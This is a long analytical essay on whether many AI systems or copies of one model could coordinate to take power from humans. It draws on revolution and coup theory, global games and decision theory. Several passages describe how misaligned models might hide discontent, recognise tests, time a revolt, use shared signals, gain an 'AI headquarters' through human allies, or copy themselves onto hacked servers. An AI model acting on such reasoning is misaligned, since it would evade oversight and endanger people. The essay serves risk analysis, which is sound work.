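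Falling prices also weaken the argument from scarcity. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later version of the same study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. In a passage that asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, they report that firms moved to more capable models, and that the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

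Drexler had noticed that specialisation could also arise inside a single network. He cited a translation model containing thousands of small "experts", which came to handle different aspects of language without being assigned to them. This is good evidence that dividing labour is efficient, but poor evidence that there will be many independent systems, because one company trains and runs all those experts as a single model.

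If general models outcompete specialized ones, agents B, C and D in the investment firm may be the same model with different instructions. The firm can still restrict what each agent is allowed to do, but not what it is able to do. If somebody gave it the company's passwords, a general model assigned to read filings could perhaps plan a theft, while a program that can only read filings could not. The general model's limited power depends on the firm's security, so a mistake in one permission could matter a great deal.

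A few suppliers also account for much of the market. In an August 2026 survey, 162 businesses named their main platform for building agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). OpenAI was the main platform for 33%, Google for 24% and Anthropic for 11%, or about two-thirds in total. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were trying several models, but most still did the bulk of their work with one.

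Usage can be even more concentrated when counted by model. In early December, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, six times as many as the next model, another version of V4.1 Flash. Because DeepSeek's model is open-weight, many companies can run it on their own machines, and no single operator can command or switch off all the instances, though they all share the same model's faults.

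### When a group works as one system

Many instances can also be better described as one system. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* uses the term "collective AGI" for a group of generally intelligent AIs that work together much as people do. Unlike Drexler's services, the members can do one another's jobs and may start out identical. Each might also have large-scale goals of its own. If Agent A broke down in such a group, the agent that had been reading filings could start running the project.

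Such a group would have some advantages over human organisations. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could in principle deal with every member directly, without middle managers. Ngo adds that a group can redesign how it works, while the parts of a single AI would fit together more rigidly. But that rigidity is probably efficient. Ngo suggests that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

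Ngo thought a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AI of equal intelligence, because its members' goals might conflict. But competition among the members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. A collective might also be harder to correct, because it is difficult to tell which member was responsible when a team does well or badly. An agent learning a new skill may get in the others' way at first, and it can then learn from the poor results to stop trying.

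One commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there was a sharp line between one AI and many, and proposed a test that involves cutting all the cables between two sets of computers and seeing whether both sides keep pursuing goals. A simple document reader would stop when its requests stopped, but a general agent with a long assignment might carry on. By this test, that agent would be a separate system, no matter how closely it had worked with the others.

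Testing each agent separately could therefore mislead evaluators about what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve problems, across many subjects, that none of their members can solve alone. They expect there may be no clear moment when a network becomes generally intelligent, and that people might not notice at once.

The evidence so far suggests that connecting agents is not enough to make them an effective group. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), pairs of agents with different information about a shared problem did worse than the best that one agent could do alone. Kim and colleagues found that mistakes multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently, and about fourfold when a coordinator checked the results. A coordinator makes a team more useful but also concentrates control in one agent, so the most effective groups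 may be those that most resemble a single system.

### An uneven kind of human-level

Premise 2 is that none of these systems could overpower humanity alone. People often support it by saying that the systems are roughly human-level and that no individual human could conquer the world. "Roughly human-level" does not describe the models of late 2026 well. They have solved famous mathematics problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but they still fell short at designing experiments in Epoch AI's tests.

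A reader of the Slate Star Codex review quoted a satirical paper about "supersized machines" that mocks one response to this problem. The paper's narrator dismisses the prospect of machines larger than humans because "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. It could refer to height, weight or volume, and any machine will be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others. The satire's point is that a crane can crush a person even if the term is unclear. Another reader replied that the separate measurements matter if the machine has to fit through a narrow tunnel.

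How dangerous an AI system is depends on how good it is at the skills needed for a particular kind of harm. A model could be worse than an ordinary office worker at most tasks and still be dangerous if it were superhuman at finding flaws in software. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, and it was not the best model available. It is therefore hard to defend the claim that no single system, whatever its average ability, could be dangerous.

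Taking power from humans and keeping it is much harder than doing damage. A system would have to protect its computers and their electricity supply, hide its plans and deal with people who fought back. It might be superhuman at several of these and still fail because it was bad at one. Uneven abilities therefore give some support to premise 2, at least while the gaps last.

Some gaps in AI ability are closing quickly. At the end of 2025, Tomašev and colleagues expected a patchwork partly because agents could not finish long tasks. Most models could not reliably complete software tasks that took a person three hours. By September 2026, Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a person about twelve hours. This compares one strong model with earlier models in general, but it is still a large change in less than a year.

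A system can also hire help for what it cannot do. Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents that sets its own objectives and pays humans only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. A single AI with money could do the same, and it could buy specialised AI services too. So a market full of cheap specialists, which is the main reason to believe premise 1, weakens premise 2. The humans trying to stop such a system could use the same market, as Drexler hoped, and they would start with far more money. But they would have to notice in time, which is difficult if each supplier sees only one ordinary-looking order.

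## Why human uprisings usually fail and how far the comparison holds

People who take comfort in a world of many AI systems assume that joint revolt is hard for humans and that AI systems would face the same obstacles. Economists and political scientists have studied the human case since the 1960s and found several reasons why people usually put up with rulers they dislike. Each reason depends on facts about the rebels. For example, fear of prison deters people who have a life outside it to lose, and uncertainty about what the neighbours think deters people who can't safely ask them. AI systems could face one of these obstacles without the other.

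### Free riding

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to get things that all their members want. If a joint effort succeeds, everyone benefits, including the people who did nothing. A self-interested member is therefore tempted to *free ride*, which means letting others bear the burden while sharing in the gains.

Another economist, Gordon Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied this to people deciding whether to rebel. Let Δp be the amount by which one person's participation raises the chance of success, G what that person gains from success, R any private reward for taking part, and C the expected cost. The person joins only if

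Δp × G + R > C

Suppose a citizen values the fall of a dictator at $100,000, and one more rebel raises the chance of success by one in a million. Joining is then worth ten cents to the citizen. If joining also carries a 1% risk of a prison term that the citizen would pay $50,000 to avoid, its expected cost is $500. The citizen stays home, and so does everyone else in the same position, although all of them would be much better off without the dictator.

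A crueller dictator doesn't change this much. If the gain from a revolution were ten times as large, joining would be worth only a dollar. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* points out that a ruthless ruler can also punish participants individually, while the benefits of a revolution are spread across the whole population. Tullock concluded that people who take part must expect a large reward that depends on their participation, such as a job under the new government.

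Revolutions do happen, so the argument must be incomplete. Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, thinks Tullock overlooked situations in which people risk or give up very little by joining. In those situations, many small acts can add up to a revolution that nobody intended. But Apolte accepts one of Tullock's main implications, that we can't infer how likely an uprising is from how badly off people are. If this carries over to AI, we learn little about whether misaligned systems will attempt a takeover from knowing how much they would gain.

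Free riding is a much smaller obstacle for small groups. If a plot needs all three of its generals and has an 80% chance of success with them, any general who stays out lowers that chance to zero. Free riding would likewise be a much smaller obstacle for three models that each act as a unit than for a million instances that decide separately.

The risks of rebelling may also be different for AI systems. An instance that works for an hour and then stops will stop whether or not it rebels, so the threat of switching it off may not deter it. Retraining would be a greater threat if the instance had goals beyond its task, because later copies might no longer pursue them. Tullock's dictator deters people by punishing only those who take part in a revolt, but a developer can't do this by retraining the whole model, because that also changes the copies that behaved well. An instance that expected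 the revolt to fail would still have a reason to stop the others from trying, since its own later copies could be changed too.

Someone also has to rebel first. *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* separates this "first-mover problem" from the problem of getting people to take part, and describes how eighteenth-century merchant sailors dealt with both. Sailors who wanted to defy their captain signed a "round robin", a document with the signatures arranged in a circle so that the captain couldn't tell who had signed first. Each signature also committed a sailor to the rebellion. This worked for a crew small enough to pass a sheet of paper around.

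### Hidden discontent and cascades

People who are willing to rebel still need to know whether others are. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, observed that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which he called "preference falsification". If most people do this, the government seems unshakeable even to its enemies, because most people around them appear to support it. It may still lose that support very quickly after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, since each person who speaks up makes it safer for others to do so. Kuran used this to explain major revolutions that nobody had anticipated.

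Good behaviour is weak evidence of loyalty when disloyalty is dangerous, as it is for an AI model that expects its developer to retrain it if it misbehaves. But developers have better ways of finding hidden discontent than dictators do. They can place thousands of copies of a model in staged situations where revolt seems safe, and read each copy's written reasoning. However, a model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

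Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much can depend on a single person. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group they must see join before they join too. Suppose 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The person with the 0% threshold breaks a window. The person with the 1% threshold sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with the 2% threshold, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

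If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable people watching a troublemaker.

For any crowd, let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are r or lower. If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, 61 people have thresholds of 60 or less, so a riot of 60 grows to 61. In the altered crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so a riot of one stays at one.

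Granovetter's model, which makes uprisings seem very fragile, assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who occasionally join too early or fail to join when they should. In one version, these people broke their threshold rule about 3% of the time on average, and the gaps between thresholds that had stopped Granovetter's riots largely ceased to matter. A riot could even start in a crowd where nobody was willing to go first, since someone might do so by chance. The effects were stronger in larger groups.

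AI models usually choose their words partly at random, and there may be many copies of each model. If a model tries to start a revolt in one run out of 100,000, about ten of a million instances will try. Other instances might not follow them. The people in Granovetter's square can all see the broken window, but an agent that extracts figures from company filings may see only those filings. Human overseers may also notice these ten before other instances do, and change the model.

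### The regime-change game

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Other researchers have used what people stand to gain and what they expect others to do to work out when they would join. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a simple version. A regime of strength θ falls if at least a fraction θ of the population attacks it. Anyone who attacks gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, where c is between 0 and 1. Anyone who doesn't attack gets 0.

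If p is the chance of success, attacking is worth p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c on average, so people should attack if they think p is greater than c. Those who stay at home get nothing from the regime's fall, so the game leaves out free riding. The only difficulty is guessing what the others will do.

Suppose θ is between 0 and 1 and is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two outcomes are then stable. If people expect everyone to attack, they all attack and the regime falls. If they expect nobody to attack, they all stay at home and the regime survives. The theory doesn't predict which will happen.

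*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) studies speculators deciding whether to bet against a government's exchange rate. It shows that the ambiguity about whether they will attack disappears if each speculator has slightly inaccurate private information about the economy. Everyone may then know that the government is weak without being sure that everyone else knows it.

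We can solve the simple game by considering a person who is indifferent between attacking and staying at home. If private information is very accurate and people started with no strong shared belief, this person has a good estimate of θ but no idea whether other people's estimates are higher or lower. Every possible size of attack therefore seems equally likely to them, a belief that Morris and Shin (2000) call "diffuse" in *Global Games*. The chance that at least a fraction θ will attack is then 1 − θ. This chance must equal c for the person to be indifferent, so the regime falls only if θ ≤ 1 − c.

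If c is 0.6, a successful rebel gains 0.4 and an unsuccessful one loses 0.6. The regime falls only if its strength is at most 0.4.

| Strength of the regime (θ) | If θ is common knowledge | With slightly inaccurate private information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | Falls | Falls |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | Could fall or survive | Falls |
| Between 0.4 and 1 | Could fall or survive | Survives |
| More than 1 | Survives | Survives |

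A regime with a strength of 0.5 would fall if half the population attacked it, and everyone who took part would be better off. It survives because people can't count on one another to join in. This explanation is the best theoretical support for the sceptics' view, since it doesn't require the rebels to be selfish, stupid or few in number.

By the same formula, their view would be weaker if AI instances lost little by failing, because c would then be low. If c were 0.2, for example, regimes with strengths of up to 0.8 would fall. If the instances could also establish common knowledge, through a message that each was sure all the others had read, they could coordinate even against the regimes in the third row of the table.

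In real life, people can try again. Angeletos and colleagues extended the game to many rounds and found that a failed attack discourages further ones. Once a regime has survived, everyone knows it was strong enough to withstand that attack, and nobody attacking again is always a stable outcome. But as people gather new private information, another attack can become possible. Long quiet periods can therefore alternate with dangerous ones even if the regime's strength never changes.

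Real people may not reason this carefully. According to *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), experiments on such games have given the theory only limited support, and theories in which people think just a few steps ahead often fit the results better. AI systems might reason more like the players in the theory, but that would not necessarily make them more rebellious in this game, because careful reasoning keeps people at home when θ is 0.5.

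### What coups show

A coup needs far fewer people than a revolution, so coups are a better guide to what a few powerful AI systems might do together. Baker and colleagues fitted a version of the regime-change game to records of coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021, treating each country in each year as one case. Of 10,764 cases, 839 (about 8%) included a coup attempt, and the plotters succeeded in 376 of those (45%).

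Broad support seemed to help a great deal. Popular coups succeeded in 71 of 82 cases, while all 198 coups recorded as conspiracies failed. The second figure may be true by definition, because a plot that the authorities break up early is likely to be recorded as a conspiracy, and a successful plot is not. Excluding conspiracies raises the success rate to 59%.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. If so, a success rate of about one-half reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and is weak evidence of how easy governments are to overthrow. The rate can stay near one-half even while attempts become much rarer. The same would be true of AI systems that would lose little by waiting. They would make few attempts, but those attempts would be well timed.

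Capozza also argues that numbers add nothing to a coup, and that plotters need weapons, authority over other people, and access to the places where power is held. By this reasoning, a hundred thousand AI agents answering customers' questions might be useless to a plot, while a dozen running a military network or a developer's training systems might be enough. The claim comes from a theoretical model and fits badly with the success of popular coups in Baker and colleagues' data. However, popular support may also be a sign that a government was already about to fall.

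Free riding also works differently in a coup. The winners purge the losers, so officers who have not taken a side may hurry to join one. A reputation for savagery helps the plotters at first, but Capozza notes that nobody wants to join a junta that is likely to turn on its own members. An AI system deciding whether to help a stronger one overthrow humans would have a similar reason to hesitate.

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants for 300 hours. About half of the attempts failed. According to Lawfare, he found that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 50% of those in Asia had at least one attempt in that period.

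Singh concluded that a coup's success depends on what officers expect other officers to do, rather than on which side has more force or is more popular. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, the plotters try to convince the armed forces that almost everyone already supports them and that any resistance is minor. They often seize the main radio station so that each officer learns from their broadcast that the coup is under way and that every other officer has heard the same thing.

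The broadcast doesn't need to be true. Singh called this tactic "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides. Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers were more likely to succeed. Senior officers can control what others know, and people more readily believe that the army will follow a general than a sergeant.

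Baker and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened if each person had been able to judge the regime's strength more accurately. In a subset of 398 coup cases, the number of successes hardly changed, rising from 173 to 173.4. The main effect was to reduce the number of large failed uprisings from three to about one. These results do not necessarily conflict with Singh's, because the broadcasts Singh studied changed what officers believed about one another. Morris and Shin had already argued that how public information is matters more than how much of it people have.

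A group of AI agents would therefore gain more from one channel that they all read than from being well informed individually. Their overseers could also read that channel, shut it down or use it to announce that a revolt had failed, as governments do in a coup when they keep control of the radio station.

### What slave revolts show

Enslaved people had much stronger reasons to rebel than army officers usually do, and in some places they greatly outnumbered their owners. Yet few of their revolts lasted long. In 1800, an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel planned to seize Richmond, Virginia, with men recruited from a wide area. On the chosen night, a storm made the roads impassable. Two enslaved men, Tom and Pharoah, had also told a slaveholder about the plan. Virginia hanged 26 people and later bought the two informers' freedom. Gabriel could offer his followers freedom only if the revolt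 succeeded, but the state could reward informers regardless of what anyone else did.

Nat Turner avoided this danger in 1831 by confiding in only a few men. They started the revolt with about half a dozen people and gathered perhaps sixty more as they went from farm to farm. They killed about 55 white people, but the militia crushed the revolt within two days. Because Turner had told so few of the people who might have helped him, the revolt was still small when the militia arrived.

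The major exception began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where enslaved people outnumbered whites by more than ten to one. Many of the leaders were plantation foremen and coachmen, whose work let them travel and carry messages. Within weeks, the rebels had burned hundreds of plantations. Their enemies were also divided, because the French Revolution had set the colony's free population against itself, and Britain and Spain soon invaded. Haiti became independent in 1804, ruled by former slaves.

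Enslaved people formed large majorities not only in Haiti but also in other Caribbean colonies where revolts failed, so numbers alone were clearly not enough. This counts against the idea that AI systems could win simply by outnumbering humans. But Haiti's revolt suggests that trusted workers who carry messages between others are unusually well placed to organise a revolt, and companies are giving many AI agents that kind of work. It also suggests that rebels have a better chance when those in power are fighting one another, as rival countries with advanced AI might be.

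### Hanson and Kokotajlo on an alliance of AI systems

Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) treats losing control of an AI as a familiar kind of problem. He expected many suppliers to offer similarly capable AI systems, which would gradually take over human roles. Competition limits how much harm anyone in such a role can do. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. An AI running an entire company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals also sometimes stop obeying company owners and governments, and Hanson thought the usual ways of handling this were mostly sufficient.

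He also thought that losing control of an AI is mainly its owner's problem, and that liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. This is most plausible when such failures are independent. If hundreds of companies used the same model and it failed all of them in the same week, insurers would face every claim at once, and other suppliers might not have enough computing power to replace it.

In an online discussion of the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that he expected AI systems to gang up on humans much as humans had ganged up on horses. Hanson replied that he could believe AI systems would become powerful, but saw no reason for them to form a coalition against humans. He said horses are much worse than humans at coordinating, and they had not built humans, brought them into a horse society and put each one to work for a particular horse. Kokotajlo answered that poor coordination was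 a big part of why the horses lost, since they could otherwise have crushed early humans or gone on strike in the twentieth century. He thought humans were just as outmatched by AI systems at coordinating.

Kokotajlo gave four reasons to expect AI systems to be better than humans at coordinating:

1. Humans are far from the best possible coordinators, so AI will eventually surpass them at this as at most other things.
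2. AI systems may have methods that humans lack, such as reading one another's source code.
3. Humans have become better at coordinating over the course of history, and this trend should continue with AI.
4. Even AI systems that were merely somewhat smarter and more rational than humans could probably manage it, since humans have carried out successful coups and uprisings.

AI systems could plausibly surpass humans eventually, but that is little evidence about what roughly human-level systems could do. To usefully read one another's code, AI systems would need technology that may not exist when they first have a chance to rebel. The historical trend has also helped governments, which now coordinate police forces, armies and surveillance far better than before. Baker and colleagues found that coup attempts had become somewhat less frequent in recent decades, while their success rate had stayed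 about the same. Better communications have evidently not given plotters a lasting advantage over governments.

Kokotajlo's argument from human coups is more relevant to systems near human level. Small groups of ordinary people have overthrown governments hundreds of times since 1950, so the task doesn't require superhuman coordination. But greater rationality might not help. In Tullock's account, a rational citizen stays at home rather than join an uprising, and many real revolutions may have depended on people who were too angry to calculate whether joining made sense.

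None of this explains why the AI systems would take the same side. Kokotajlo argued that their goals would probably differ from those of humans, even if they also differed from one another, so an alliance of all the AI systems against humans would be an obvious one to form. He thought humans and most of the AI systems might instead gang up on a single AI. But as humans became weaker, they would be less useful, and the AI systems would eventually have little reason to keep them as allies.

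This assumes that the division between AI systems and humans would matter more than any other division among them. Hanson's point that each AI would start out serving particular people is a reason to doubt this, and so are the divided loyalties Paulson expected, at least if training has made the AI systems care about the people they work for.

Kokotajlo did not think that starting out as servants would make much difference, and he used a thought experiment to explain why. In 1500, European explorers find an island called Atlantis, whose people have the technology of the ancient Greeks. High cliffs make invasion impossible. The Atlanteans trade with the Europeans and bring many of them to the island as slaves, servants and craftsmen. But for religious reasons, no Atlantean may learn a foreign language or understand how European technology works. By 1800, the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans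 by 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy, including its management and research.

Although the Atlanteans chose every step of this and the Europeans began in subordinate positions, Kokotajlo thought it very implausible that the Atlanteans would stay in control. He thought they should have worried long before 1800. The ban on foreign ideas represents the fact that humans can't keep up with AI research, however hard they try.

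The story is a good argument that gradual change isn't safe in itself, but weaker evidence that AI systems would unite. The Europeans arrive sharing languages, religions and loyalties that the Atlanteans don't have, so they begin with much of the solidarity that Hanson doubted. In a closer comparison, the Atlanteans would raise the newcomers from birth and choose what to teach them. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AI systems gives humans a huge advantage, but only if they use it to align the systems or limit their abilities. He also thought it might be possible to train AI systems to betray one another, though he didn't expect developers to do this by default.

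### Whether the usual restraints would apply

Matthew Barnett, who has written about the economics of advanced AI, made a case similar to Hanson's in an online discussion about military coups. He argued that people who imagine "the AI" seizing power often treat something like a billion copies of a future model as a single agent. The copies would have to organise themselves, avoid detection and keep control afterwards. These are serious obstacles for human plotters, and greater intelligence would not automatically remove them. One participant replied that copies of a model are a special case because their values are probably very similar.

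The usual restraints on human coups seem to work unevenly. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that a coup in the previous five years is associated with an increase of about ten percentage points in predicted risk. A coup shows other officers that it can be done and makes it seem more normal. Angeletos and colleagues found that a failed attack discourages the next. The two findings may be compatible, because the LSE figure also covers successful coups, and past coups may be a sign that a government is weak. The LSE analysis also found a higher risk in countries whose courts place stronger limits on the executive, so legal checks don't reliably prevent coups.

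Some restraints seem to work by making a coup less worthwhile. Baker and colleagues estimated that there would have been about 7% fewer coups if countries had been one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) more democratic. In their model, this is because plotters have less to gain. Measures meant to protect a government from its own army did not seem to make it stronger. Countries with more of these measures had weaker governments on average, but this doesn't show that the measures fail, because the most likely explanation is that frightened governments adopt them.

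Barnett also thought that AI systems would have less to gain from a coup if they could pursue their aims legally, for instance by earning money and acquiring rights. He expected them to end up with most of the world's wealth and power anyway, probably through a gradual and lawful transition, so he disagreed with Kokotajlo more about how AI systems would come to power than about whether they would. Another participant objected that AI systems might keep the peace among themselves under laws that protected humans no more than human laws protect stray dogs. Barnett agreed that this was possible, but thought humans might keep up by improving their own minds, or stay relevant through trade and through the human institutions that AI systems would inherit.

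## How copies of the same model could act together

Copies of one model could be unusually good at conspiring because they can be very numerous and start out identical. Developers can run so many because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it, even for a long time. Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates the number for a model with the abilities of a person working remotely from a computer. It assumes that training takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the same computation could run about 300 million copies for a year.

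That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at 5 billion. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and run more copies. He adapted his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values consistent with such a model arriving around 2036.

### The count in 2026

Models now take far less computation to train than Karnofsky assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token to run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* assumes that a model serves each user at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, a copy of GPT-5 would need 3.5 to 21 trillion operations a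 second.

| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Figures for recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10^30 | 10^26 |
| Operations per second to run | 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 2.1 × 10^13 |
| Copies for a year | 300 million | 150,000 to 900,000 |

The count is much lower because the training compute is ten thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's figure, while the compute needed to run each copy is only about 5 to 30 times smaller. This rough estimate combines one company's training compute with another's running compute. According to a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's very largest models may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. Hardware that trained the model in three months could run four times as many copies as the table gives.

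backslashN drew a different lesson from Anthropic's figure. If good models take so little computation, a treaty that monitors only the largest clusters of computers could miss many developers able to train one. That would be bad for the treaty, but more developers might also mean more distinct models, each with a smaller share of the copies.

Developers can also run a model on hardware they didn't use to train it. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI had enough chips to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. One digital worker is the amount of GPT-5 output that matches a person's working day, counting only tasks GPT-5 can do.

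The total for the whole industry is larger still. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once on the chips manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33–171 million agents using the best models. About 1.9 billion could run using the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents work nights and weekends, those using the best models could work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much as computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

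Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of AIs therefore looks attainable across the industry, but not on one company's training cluster. If a third of the agents using the best models ran on the same one, that model would have 11–57 million copies. These copies would still lack some of the abilities Karnofsky assumed.

### Shared goals

Millions of copies could act together if they all wanted the same state of the world. Suppose every copy of a model wants the world to contain as many solar panels as possible and doesn't care who builds them. A copy then gains nothing by leaving a revolt to the others, because staying out only makes the revolt a little less likely to succeed.

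Tullock's arithmetic favors joining in this case. If the citizen who stood to gain only ten cents by joining cared equally about a million fellow citizens with as much to gain, joining would be worth $100,000, far more than the $500 expected cost.

Each copy may also have less to lose by joining a takeover. If humans switch it off, it loses nothing it wants, as long as the others keep building. It would still want to avoid harming the shared goal, for example by alerting humans too early, so it might wait a long time for a good chance to rebel.

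Copies of a model can all have the same goal and still conflict if the goal refers to the copy itself. For example, two copies bidding for the same contract for different customers may each have the goal "my customer wins", but only one can achieve it. Philosophers call such goals *agent-relative*, and goals like the one about solar panels *agent-neutral*. This distinction helps answer Paulson's objection that humans are very alike and still fall out. Much of what humans have in common is a desire for food, safety and status for themselves and their families, and making them more alike in this respect would not make them more united.

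It is hard to say which kind of goal a misaligned model would have. Companies reward models for finishing the current task and pleasing the current user, which seems likely to produce agent-relative goals. But they also try to give models general values, such as a concern for honesty or for preventing harm, that do not depend on which user a copy is serving. If training distorted such a value, every copy might share the distorted version and want the same changes to the world.

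### Correlated choice

Copies with selfish goals might still cooperate if each expected the others to decide as it does. The tendency of similar agents in similar situations to decide alike without communicating is called *correlated choice*.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two copies of a model are doing separate jobs on an overloaded computer. Each can share the processor fairly or grab as much as possible. The points below measure each copy's progress on its own job, with the first copy's points first.

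| | Second copy shares | Second copy grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy shares** | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| **First copy grabs** | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The dilemma arises because each copy cares only about its own job. If both cared only about their combined progress, both would share, because sharing would raise the total from 5 to 6 if the other copy shared and from 2 to 5 if the other grabbed.

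According to *causal decision theory*, the right action is the one with the best effects. Neither copy can affect what the other decides. Grabbing gives a copy 5 points instead of 3 if the other shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other grabs. Both copies should therefore grab, which gets them 1 point each.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action after which the agent would expect the best outcome. Let q be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice. A copy that shares can expect 3q points, and a copy that grabs can expect q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Sharing is better if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Identical copies with identical information and no randomness would have a q of 1, so each would share and get three points.

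Defenders of causal decision theory object that this confuses evidence with influence. They compare it to skipping a blood test because a bad result would be bad news. A copy that shares could have had more by grabbing, whatever the other copy did. Defenders of evidential decision theory answer that a pair of copies following their theory reliably ends up with more than a pair following the causal theory, and that both pairs could have predicted this. The causal theorist can reply that the situation rewards irrational agents. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

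To predict whether models would revolt, we need to know how they would actually choose, whichever theory is right. A model could also share the processor for reasons unrelated to either theory, such as training that rewarded politeness. Correlation only makes copies choose alike, so if training has made the model loyal to humans, humans would have millions of loyal copies.

### What a bloc could overthrow

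The regime-change game shows how much attackers could gain by acting as a single agent. Independent agents with slightly inaccurate private information bring down a regime only if its strength θ is at most 1 − c, where c is what an attacker loses if the regime survives.

Suppose instead that the whole population consists of copies that are certain to choose alike. If they follow evidential decision theory, each compares the outcome if everyone attacks with the outcome if nobody does. Any regime with θ ≤ 1 falls if everyone attacks, and each copy gains 1 − c rather than the 0 it would get if nobody attacked, so they all attack. If c is 0.6, they can overthrow regimes with strengths of up to 1, while independent agents can overthrow only those with strengths of up to 0.4. The difference is c, so acting as a bloc helps most when the rebels would lose most from a failed revolt.

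Copies that follow causal decision theory might not all attack. Each should attack only if it expects the others to, so it is also a stable outcome for none of them to attack. Copies with a shared goal have a similar problem, since they can want the same result without knowing when to start. Both kinds of copies could solve this by agreeing on a signal. The dispute over decision theory matters less in this regime-change game than in the prisoner's dilemma. A causal reasoner would join any revolt it expected to succeed, but in the prisoner's dilemma it betrays its partner even when it is sure the partner will cooperate.

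A world with three models falls between a single bloc and a million independent agents. Suppose each model controls a third of the instances and decides for all of them, and c is still 0.6. A model on the borderline between attacking and staying out assigns equal probability to neither, one or both of the others attacking. To overthrow a regime with a strength of 0.6, it needs at least one of them to attack. The chance of that is two-thirds, which is greater than c, so it attacks. At a strength of 0.8 it needs both, and the chance of that is only one-third, so it stays out. The three models can therefore overthrow regimes with strengths of up to two-thirds without any agreement between them, which gives them much of the advantage of a single bloc.

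Even if all the AI systems acted together, a takeover would fail if humans could attack or shut down enough of the servers quickly. Karnofsky accepted that humans might be able to do this if they realised what the systems were attempting, because most of the servers are in a few places. He therefore thought the systems would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. A human ally might buy or rent it for them, so that it looked like an ordinary business to the authorities.

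This preparation might require only a few copies, or even one. Karnofsky also considered a world in which humans ran very few advanced AI systems and left most computers free for other uses. In that world, one AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit some human helpers and make money to rent more machines. He quotes Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Human plotters have to find people who already agree with them, and they risk approaching an informer each time. A model could copy itself instead, although it would still have to hide the extra computing.

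### Why copies might not act as one

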